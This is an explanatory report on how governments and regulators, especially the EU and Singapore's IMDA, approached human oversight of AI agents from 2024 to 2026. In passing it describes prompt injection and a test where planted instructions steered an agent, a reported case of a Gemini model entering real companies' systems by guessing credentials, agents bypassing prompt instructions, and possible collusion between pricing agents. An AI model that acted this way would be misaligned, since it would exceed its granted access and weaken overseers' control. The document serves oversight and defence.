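# Official guidance on AI agents, 2024 to 2026: what governments and regulators say about human oversight

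## What an AI agent is, and the oversight rules that came before

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal over several steps and acts on other systems along the way, for example by sending an email, changing a database record or making a payment. The agents that regulators are now concerned with run on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, supervise, correct and stop an AI system. Between late 2025 and the end of 2026, governments, privacy authorities, cyber agencies, standards bodies and financial regulators published their first texts aimed specifically at agents. Most are voluntary or advisory. The rules that came before them were mostly written with decision-support tools in mind, which produce a score, prediction or recommendation for a person to act on.

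### The parts of an agent

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, gives a full account of what an agent consists of in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA says there is no agreed definition and instead describes the features agents have in common. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

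Suppose an office worker asks her employer's agent to get her to Lyon for a meeting on the 14th, find a hotel near the station, keep the total under 400 euros and put everything in her calendar. A language model reads the request and works out what to do next. Standing instructions from the employer set the agent's role and limits, such as booking only second-class fares. Memory holds what the agent may need later, such as her preference for morning trains or the hotel she has already turned down. The model plans by writing out a series of steps, which here are to check the calendar, search trains, compare hotels, book, and update the calendar. Tools connect the agent to other systems, in this case a rail booking service, a hotel site, the calendar and the company card. Protocols are common formats for connections, such as the Model Context Protocol between an agent and its tools, or the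 Agent2Agent Protocol between agents.

In May 2026 IMDA added two safety components to its list. Controls limit what the agent may see, use or change, constrain its behaviour while it works, or make it wait for a person's approval. Logging and monitoring record its actions and decisions so that someone can reconstruct what happened.

A decision-support tool given the same request returns a list of trains and hotels. The worker chooses and pays, so she can catch a mistake in the list before spending any money. An agent skips that check unless someone builds it back in. If the agent takes the 14th to mean next month, it buys the ticket, books the room and fills in the calendar, all for the same wrong date, and she may not find out until she is at the station. IMDA regards the underlying risks as familiar ones: ordinary software flaws, invented facts, bias, leaked data, and prompt injection,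 where text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. But their effects are different in an agent, where a model that misreads a request produces a wrong plan and the tools carry it out.

IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Some agents work only in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, while others can reach the organisation's databases or outside services. Permission to read data gives an agent a smaller action-space than permission to write it. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal. An agent told to use its own judgement has much more autonomy than one that follows a detailed procedure. Autonomy also depends on the degree of human involvement, for which IMDA lists four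 levels.

An agent can have a lot of one property and little of the other. A booking agent with the company card and a rigid script can spend a lot of money but decides almost nothing. A research agent that can read any website in any order, but has no write access, decides a great deal but can change very little. Computer-use agents are a difficult case because their main tool is a whole computer and browser. Their action-space approaches whatever a person using that computer could do, and nobody has listed the permitted functions in advance.

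Several agents can divide a job by working in sequence, under a supervising agent, or as a swarm whose members hand work to one another. IMDA says this can help with control, because each agent can have its own narrow permissions, whereas a single agent would have access to every tool. It also warns that outcomes become less predictable when many agents interact.

The European Commission defines an agent more broadly. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the EU's AI law, requires only that an agent can take in input from its environment and execute actions that may affect that environment. It notes that some people use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents. IMDA also applies the term to a single agent. The difference has few consequences so far, since neither text attaches a legal duty to the label.

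### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since May 2018. Under Article 22, as adopted in 2016, people have a right not to face decisions that rest on automated processing alone, such as profiling, if the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. Standard examples are refusing a loan application online and rejecting a job applicant when no human has looked at the file. Data-protection authorities read the article as prohibiting the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data, from making such decisions, whether or not the person objects.

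A controller may automate the decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Where the controller relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, which are not binding in themselves, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank could not meet that test by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had supplied a score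 to a bank that then refused a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank drew strongly on it. A tool that only advises can therefore fall under Article 22 if its advice determines the decision in practice.

The article protects people only against significant decisions about them. An agent that deletes the wrong folder or pays a supplier twice may do serious damage without the article applying.

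### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, approaches oversight through system design. Its Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that an outside body must already assess under EU product law (Annex I of the Act). Or its intended use may fall in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

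Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. A provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system), or do both.

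The article then lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An example of an overseer is a recruiter in charge of a system that ranks job applicants.

- The recruiter can understand what the system is able and unable to do, and can monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results, such as a week in which every applicant over fifty drops to the bottom.
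- The recruiter can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right.
- The recruiter can interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.7 might be a predicted chance of success or merely a position in this month's pile.
- The recruiter can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- The recruiter can intervene while the system is running, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

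The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Automation bias comes up in almost every discussion of human oversight. It leads people to accept a system's wrong recommendations and to miss faults that the system has failed to flag. The bias grows stronger when a system performs well. A recruiter who has checked two hundred rankings and found them sensible has little reason to study the next one, so the check is weakest where errors have become rare. The Act requires only that overseers be in a position to "remain aware" of the tendency. Nothing in Article 14 expressly obliges anyone to measure the bias or to show that overseers do catch errors, although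 a court might one day read that into the word "effectively". The article also singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which suggests that lawmakers saw the danger mainly in advice. IMDA thinks automation bias has become a bigger concern as agents grow more capable.

The power to stop a system raises a different difficulty, because it can be hard to say what a "safe state" would be for an agent partway through a task. Halting a ranking tool leaves a half-sorted list, but halting the travel agent after it has booked the train and before it has booked the hotel leaves a ticket the company has paid for and no hotel room.

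Article 14 does not yet apply. It was originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

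Legislators said they set the new dates because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, shows that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Agent developers often replace the underlying model, so whether the rules apply to an existing agent may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

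Under the Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, a general-purpose agent can be classed as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes the use it excludes. For example, a company that advertises a general office agent with a video of it sifting CVs would have a weak case for saying it had excluded recruitment. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work among several components, because the Commission would assess the combined system as a whole, and this applies to agentic systems too. Freshfields adds that putting a human in the process does not by itself take a system out of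 the high-risk class, though it may support an argument that the system does only limited or preparatory work.

### Singapore's 2020 framework

Singapore left the degree of human oversight to each organisation's management. Its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued the second edition of a general AI governance framework on 21 January 2020 (PDPC, *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available*, 2020). The framework is voluntary and has no legal force (Data Protection Report, *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, 2020). Organisations that follow it decide what they want from AI, weigh that against the risks, and then choose one of three degrees of human involvement.

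With a human in the loop, the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. The PDPC gives the example of a doctor who consults an AI system about an unfamiliar condition and then makes the diagnosis. With a human over the loop, the system runs while a person supervises and can take over or adjust it, as a driver does when changing a satellite navigation route to avoid traffic. With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them, as with a shop's automatic product suggestions.

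To choose among them, an organisation places the decision on a grid according to the severity and probability of harm to a person or organisation. Both depend on the setting. A wrong diagnosis in a hospital is a more serious error than a wrong recommendation in a clothes shop. In the PDPC's worked example, an online shop wants to recommend food products automatically. A poor suggestion does little harm because customers still decide whether to buy, so the shop can leave the human out of the loop however common poor suggestions are. It should still review that choice regularly.

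The PDPC acknowledged in a footnote that its two axes leave out other factors, including whether the harm is physical, whether it can be reversed, and whether human involvement is feasible at all. It considered a human in the loop unworkable in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless cars. By 2026, reversibility had become one of the few factors IMDA starts with when assessing an agent's risk.

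Human review of every decision is sometimes infeasible. The ride-hailing company Grab was allocating more than 5,000 trips a minute, too many for staff to review one by one, and a poor match between driver and passenger rarely endangered anybody. Grab therefore left humans out of the individual allocations but kept reviewing the model's performance.

Suade Labs, a London company that sells software for financial regulation, used two types of human oversight in the same product. It kept a human in the loop for regulatory analysis, where errors are expensive and judging the results takes expertise, and a human over the loop for tuning the model. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC advised that a person should be able to take control or, where this is impossible, that the system should allow a safe shutdown.

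### Law, binding rules, guidance and exploratory reports

The word "must" has a different legal force in each of these documents. Legislatures pass laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act, courts apply them, and breaking them has consequences. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, can order companies within its remit to comply, fine them, and add periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

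Binding rules come from an authority that a legislature has empowered to make them. The Commission, for example, may add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, and companies must then comply as if those uses had been on the list from the start. Many financial regulators can write rules for the firms they supervise.

Regulatory guidance explains how an authority reads the law and what it expects. It creates no new duty, and a court may disagree with it. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission acknowledges that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidance still has practical force. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the draft to influence how regulators classify systems, and under the amended Act, member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties.

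Some official texts have less authority than guidance. In an exploratory report, a regulator describes a technology and considers the questions it may raise, often before reaching a view, so a company that ignores the report breaks no rule. Voluntary frameworks like Singapore's make firm recommendations, but these are not based on a legal obligation. Technical standards can be voluntary and still have legal effect. Companies don't have to follow the EU's harmonised standards for high-risk AI, but if they do, regulators presume that they meet the corresponding requirements.

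### Official texts on agents

The EU has no separate law on agents. The Commission says on its help site that the AI Act's existing definitions are wide enough to cover them, so the ordinary rules apply: the bans on harmful manipulation, the transparency duties that took effect on 2 August 2026 and, for high-risk agents, Article 14 once it takes effect. This answer is not binding, and the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a report by the law firm ECIJA, shows that the Commission held this position by 12 May 2026 ("brokers" is a mistranslation of "agents").

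The amending law of July 2026 includes the term "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that certify high-risk systems, under emerging technologies that no other code covers. The entry does not affect how anyone should oversee an agent.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that some legal experts questioned how far regulators' powers reach under the existing rules, after several AI models escaped their test environments. In one case, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test by guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

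Two months later, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they argued that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. The Commission does not have to follow this advice.

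Privacy authorities have done more on agents than legislators have. The French authority, the CNIL, published a note on agentic AI and data protection during France's 2026 G7 presidency and linked it to its work with the other G7 privacy authorities. *Agentic AI*, on the law blog Inside Global Tech, places the note after texts from the British and Spanish authorities and from IMDA.

| Date | Issuer | Text | Legal status |
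|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 | IMDA, Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Voluntary framework |
| By 12 May 2026 | European Commission | Answer on how the AI Act covers agents | Non-binding, preliminary |
| 19 May 2026 | European Commission | Guidelines on high-risk classification, with a passage on agentic systems | Draft; non-binding |
| By mid-2026 | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Addendum on securing agentic AI | Consultation draft |
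| 8 July 2026; in force 27 July 2026 | European Union | Regulation 2026/1744, with one mention of agentic AI | Law |
| Before the CNIL note | Information Commissioner's Office, UK | Report on agentic AI | Exploratory report |
| Before the CNIL note | Spanish Data Protection Agency | Guidance on agentic AI | Regulatory guidance |
| 2026 | CNIL, France | Note on agentic AI and data protection | Regulator's commentary |
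| 16 November 2026 | Scientific advisers and ethics group of the European Commission | Joint statement on the next phase of AI | Advice to the Commission |

The table is incomplete. Six national cyber agencies, the US standards institute NIST and several financial regulators have also published on agents. China, South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong and Australia are not in the table, but their governments may have issued guidance too.

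The table has no entry for 2024 either, though this doesn't prove that no authority wrote about agents that year. The important European text of 2024 was the AI Act, which has no category for agents but applies to them through its general definitions.

Singapore has the most visible claim to being first. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the framework "first-of-its-kind" and dates its launch to the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The launch came before the CNIL's note and several months before the earliest firm date for the Commission's answer. The January date alone does not show that the framework came before the British and Spanish texts, or before the draft from Singapore's own Cyber Security Agency, which IMDA drew on for its diagram of an agent's parts. The claim is easier to defend if "kind" means a general governance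 framework for organisations that deploy agents, rather than a privacy regulator's report or a security addendum.

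## Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

Singapore's framework is a set of recommendations for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced version 1.0 on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and added another case study on 5 June.

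Both versions are voluntary, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Singapore has no legislation specifically on AI. IMDA usually says that organisations "should consider" a measure. Firmer rules may follow. In early October 2026, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The ministry's position was that existing guidelines apply in the meantime (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). The work was still under way a month later, when another minister described it to Parliament (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

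IMDA groups the recommendations into four dimensions: limits on risk before deployment, human accountability, technical controls, and the responsibilities of end users.

### Limiting risk before deployment

Like the 2020 framework, this one starts from how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. IMDA then lists the features of an agent that make harm more likely or more severe.

| Factor | Affects | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
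|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | An internal knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Writing to it |
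| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider (new in version 1.5) | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
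| System complexity (new in version 1.5) | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents deciding together |

Access to external systems affects both, because an agent that sends data to an outside service can leak it, and one that reads the open web can pick up a prompt injection. Version 1.5 adds that an action can be hard to reverse because of the obligations it creates. An agent can move a meeting again, but once it has agreed to a sale, the buyer may hold the organisation to the deal.

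IMDA sets no scores or thresholds for these factors. It says some risk will always remain and leaves each organisation to judge whether it can tolerate that risk. It also notes that an ordinary fixed program suits some jobs better than an agent.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, applied such factors when it replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The employee who raised the ticket confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30 per cent, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining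 10 per cent, which includes production deployments and security changes.

Dayos treats everything in the largest group as fully reversible, which seems generous for access requests. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but it can't undo whatever someone read in the meantime. The employee who confirms the fix is also the one who wanted the access, so they have little reason to object.

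Once an organisation has chosen a use, IMDA recommends limiting what the agent can do. Under the security rule of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access its task requires, so a coding assistant that already has current software documentation may not need to search the web. For routine work, the organisation can write a fixed procedure instead of letting the agent choose its steps. It should also have a way to take a faulty agent offline, and should run risky work in a sealed environment. Version 1.5 adds a preference for limits that hold whatever the model does, because an access control that stops an agent from calling a tool is more reliable than an instruction not to call it.

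Bank of Singapore's case study describes agents so limited that they are in effect a decision-support tool. They read tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. They start only when a set workflow triggers them, and designated staff validate and approve the memo.

Access controls depend on knowing which agent is requesting access and for whom. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle this poorly. They are usually designed for one person per account and fixed permissions, but an agent may serve several people with different rights or create other agents and delegate work to them. For now, IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether it is acting independently or for someone. In version 1.5, IMDA asks for cryptographically verifiable identities, all issued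 from one central system. Permissions should be narrow and temporary, and an agent should not be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, users cannot give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Version 1.0 covered interactions between agents only briefly, noting that a mistake can spread and that joint outcomes can be unpredictable. Version 1.5 adds agent sprawl, where an organisation loses central control of the agents it runs, and several ways for agents to fail together. Agents may interpret the same request differently or work against each other, as when a customer-support agent offers refunds that a revenue-protection agent blocks. Pricing agents at rival companies might watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. IMDA says researchers have studied this in pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models.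 Testing each agent alone will not reveal such behaviour, and testing for it is harder when the agents belong to different organisations.

### Accountability inside and outside the organisation

The organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for what it does. IMDA suggests that the organisation's leaders decide the permitted uses and the limits on data, that product teams build, test and monitor the agent, and that security teams set baseline protections and attack the system to look for weaknesses. Users must follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

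PwC Singapore divides the work on a report-drafting system in a similar way. A named owner is accountable for appropriate use and proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the system and manages changes to the model, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

Version 1.0 of the framework grouped companies that provide platforms for building agents with companies that sell finished agents. Version 1.5 separates them, which is sensible because a deployer may depend on both, and it's possible that neither controls the whole system. IMDA tells deployers to specify in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask for records of the agent's tool calls. If a supplier can't provide adequate controls, IMDA says the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. When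 purchased software includes an agent, the drug company MSD by default lets the agent act only within that software, because the vendor may not have tested actions across platforms.

IMDA leaves it to contracts to determine who pays when an agent causes a loss, and advises deployers to reassess the risk if the contract has gaps.

### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which differ mainly in how often the agent must stop for approval. The office worker from the previous section, whose agent is booking a trip to Lyon on a 400-euro budget, would have a different role at each level.

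- "Agent proposes, human operates": a person reviews and approves every action. The worker approves the calendar check, each search and each booking.
- "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. The worker approves the train ticket and the hotel, and can step in if the search is going badly.
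- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails, such as before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. The worker hears from the agent only if the trip will cost more than 400 euros or a booking falls through.
- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The worker finds the trip in her calendar.

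Suppose again that the agent has picked the wrong month. If the worker must approve each booking, she may notice the mistake before paying. A spending limit is a poor way to catch this kind of misunderstanding, because an agent that asks only about trips over 400 euros will book a cheaper ticket for the wrong month without asking.

The 2020 framework had a grid for matching human involvement to risk. The new one does not, and IMDA does not say which level of involvement suits which combination of factors. MSD made its own scale with five levels of agency. Its less independent agents go through a light review, while more independent ones need closer assessment and technical enforcement of the company's rules as they run.

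### Checkpoints in place of continuous oversight

IMDA concedes in both versions that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". Version 1.5 adds that agents act so fast that overseers struggle to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that people who must continuously approve actions become prone to automation bias or stop paying attention to alerts.

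If a hypothetical agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, checking them all takes almost 17 hours. If only 2 per cent of the actions need approval, the reviewer can check those 40 in 20 minutes. The other 1,960 go ahead without prior human review, so their safety depends on automated monitoring and limits set in advance.

IMDA proposes replacing continuous oversight with approval checkpoints at selected actions, training and auditing for the people who give approval, and automated monitoring of everything else. It suggests four kinds of checkpoint.

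High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, and anything that may create legal liability. Irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, such as an agent opening a database it doesn't need for its job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain price.

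The categories overlap and do not always determine whether an action needs approval. IMDA lists payments as irreversible, yet under "agent operates, human approves" small payments need no approval. An organisation could reasonably decide that it can afford to lose a few small sums. Checkpoints for unusual behaviour need more preparation than the others because someone must first work out what is normal.

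Monitoring software can raise an alert when an agent repeatedly fails to call a tool or tries to enter a system without permission. It can also look for unusual sequences of actions, and one agent can monitor another. Version 1.5 adds that the system should refuse by default if no supervisor is reachable or if an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. Otherwise, an agent working overnight might go ahead because nobody had objected.

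### What an approval request should contain

In version 1.0, IMDA advised that approval requests should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. Version 1.5 adds that they should make the risk clear and include useful extra information, such as a confidence score. The reviewer's response should fit the decision. A yes or no is enough for a request to access a database, but a reviewer looking at a whole plan may do better to edit it. For high-risk actions, IMDA now suggests that reviewers could have to justify their approval or rejection in writing.

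CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, illustrates these choices. By default it can read files and list folders without asking, but it needs approval to edit a file, fetch a web page or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Rules determine whether it can use outside tools freely, only with approval, or not at all. Users and organisations can loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, such as an internal documentation site, so that engineers don't face constant approval requests.

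In Tencent's CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command is permanent for the project or command. This is odd, because a shell command can do much more damage than a file edit. As a safeguard, CodeBuddy checks for suspicious variations on approved commands. If an engineer has approved a command that downloads documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again.

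When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it adds an explanation in plain language. One such explanation states that the agent will make a compressed backup of a database, where it will save the file, and that the original will stay unchanged. This makes the request easier to read, but an engineer who doesn't understand the command must take the explanation on trust. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe its actions. It also wants reviewers to have enough expertise to judge the work, and gives the example of people who generate software with an agent but lack the engineering knowledge to tell whether the code is robust.

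### Auditing the people who approve

Version 1.0 recommended regular audits of human oversight in a single line, without explaining how to do them. In version 1.5, IMDA proposes two measurements. The override rate is how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposed actions, and a low rate may mean they approve everything. Response time is how long a review takes, and short reviews may indicate fatigue or automation bias. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

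These measurements are more useful than a bare instruction to audit, but they are hard to interpret on their own, because a very good agent would also produce a low override rate. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's requests are wrong, independently of each other, and a reviewer sees 200 a week. A perfect reviewer would reject two in an average week, and in about 13 per cent of weeks would correctly reject none. The organisation needs a separate estimate of the agent's error rate to distinguish this reviewer from one who clicks "approve" every time, perhaps by having a second person recheck a sample.

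Response times have a similar problem. Reviews get faster with experience, and should also get faster if the organisation follows IMDA's advice to keep requests short. Comparing reviewers helps to find one careless person in a careful team, but not when the whole team has stopped reading, because nobody stands out. IMDA says only that the figures "may" signal a problem and sets no threshold for either, so they are best used as a reason to look more closely.

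The other remedy is to train reviewers in how agents typically fail, for example by reasoning inconsistently or relying on an outdated policy. Version 1.5 adds that an agent's human-like design may also influence reviewers.

### Controls, testing and roll-out

Technical controls can stop some mistakes before they reach a reviewer. IMDA suggests having the agent summarise its understanding of a task and ask for clarification before starting, which might well have caught the wrong month in the Lyon example. Tools can require inputs in a strict format, and limits on how often an agent may call a tool can keep it from overwhelming another system. For higher-risk actions, version 1.5 again favours fixed rules over instructions in a prompt, except for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, which another model may be better at spotting.

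IMDA recommends that organisations test agents before deployment to check whether they complete their tasks, follow policy, use the right tools in the right order and cope with errors. Policy tests should check whether agents ask for approval when required. Because agents do not behave the same way each time, organisations should repeat tests under varied conditions and examine the steps as well as the final result.

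Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, tested agents that operate a computer and browser. In one trial, an agent helped people apply for social assistance and was checked for whether it left out irrelevant personal details. It included them in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it received. In another trial, testers planted malicious instructions in a chatbot's replies, and the agent sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses. IMDA's summary doesn't give failure rates for these trials.

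At the framework's launch in January, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced plans for more detailed testing guidance (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). IMDA followed on 14 October with a starter kit that checks the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step process that starts with identifying risks and designing tests. The same day, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*).

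Since tests cannot cover everything, IMDA advises releasing agents gradually, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It gave them only to its own staff, kept them away from critical systems and barred them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. In the next phase, which was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5, GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers elsewhere in government and then to contractors, with access to an approved list of tools. It also let users run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval, because constant requests were tiring the people answering them.

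The framework says that once an agent is in use, its operators should log what it does and decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may require pausing the agent until someone has looked into it, and a catastrophic failure may call for shutting the agent down. Version 1.5 adds that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure.

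It also adds advice on managing changes, because a small alteration to one agent can have large effects in a complex system. New models, modified tools, business changes, worsening performance and new legal requirements can all trigger a review. A model update may need a full governance review, while a minor change can have a lighter one. IMDA's example of a minor change is refining a prompt. Organisations should treat that example with care, because prompts often contain an agent's limits, and changing a few words may matter more than changing the model.

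### End users and the loss of basic skills

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers contacting a support service, from employees who use agents in their own work. Customers mainly need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Version 1.5 specifies that this notice should appear in the interface itself, not only in separate documents. The software company Workday also tells users what its recruitment agent cannot do, such as make hiring decisions.

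IMDA says organisations may ask users to double-check all the information an agent gives them. This is reasonable for an employee who knows the subject, but a customer may have no way to check, so the organisation should not rely heavily on such a request as a safeguard.

Employees who work with agents also need training. They should know which tasks and data to keep away from an agent, how to give it instructions, and how to recognise common failures such as getting stuck in a loop after an error. IMDA is also concerned about basic skills, because agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks from which new staff normally learn a job. Version 1.5 adds that when an agent fails, an organisation may have nobody who remembers how to carry out a critical process by hand. It recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving staff enough training and practice to keep them.

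This affects oversight because approval checkpoints need people who know the work well enough to spot a mistake. A company that gives all its junior work to agents may have competent reviewers while those who learned the job beforehand are still there, but struggle to replace them when they leave.

### OpenClaw: what to allow, gate and bar

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw began as a hobby project and quickly became popular after its release in November 2025. The case study, which is voluntary like the framework, draws on the experience of GovTech, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and companies including Grab and Microsoft.

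OpenClaw needs careful limits because it has few by default. It inherits the access rights of whoever installs it, including access to all their files, unless the user turns on sandboxing. In a shared chat channel, it may take instructions from any participant. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, including more than ten in the highest severity category and over 100 in the second-highest. Users can also download add-ons called skills, and by mid-February a security company had found 824 malicious ones on a public marketplace.

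The recommendations in the case study can be sorted into three groups.

| Treatment | Actions and access |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Low-risk tasks, by agents with narrow roles and access only to the files and applications they need |
| Gated by human approval | Financial transactions; running code in production systems; deleting critical data; sending messages outside on the organisation's behalf |
| Barred or advised against | Use in mission-critical systems; administrator accounts; installation on a main device that holds sensitive data; direct access to passwords and keys; control over the agent's own kill switch, network rules or logs |

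The groups are not fully consistent. IMDA advises companies not to use the open-source version in core production systems, and individuals not to use it for financial transactions, but it also lists both uses among the actions that need approval. IMDA may intend the approval rule for hardened versions, or for organisations that go ahead despite the advice.

IMDA says that, where possible, software outside the agent should block the action until a person approves it, because the agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Organisations should then test the block. For example, if someone asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", it should stop, show which files it intends to delete and wait for approval. Testers should also try this deep into a long task and check what the agent does when a person refuses approval.

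Passwords and keys are handled similarly. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a separate service inserts the real credential as the request leaves. The agent never holds the credential, so an attacker can't extract it from the agent.

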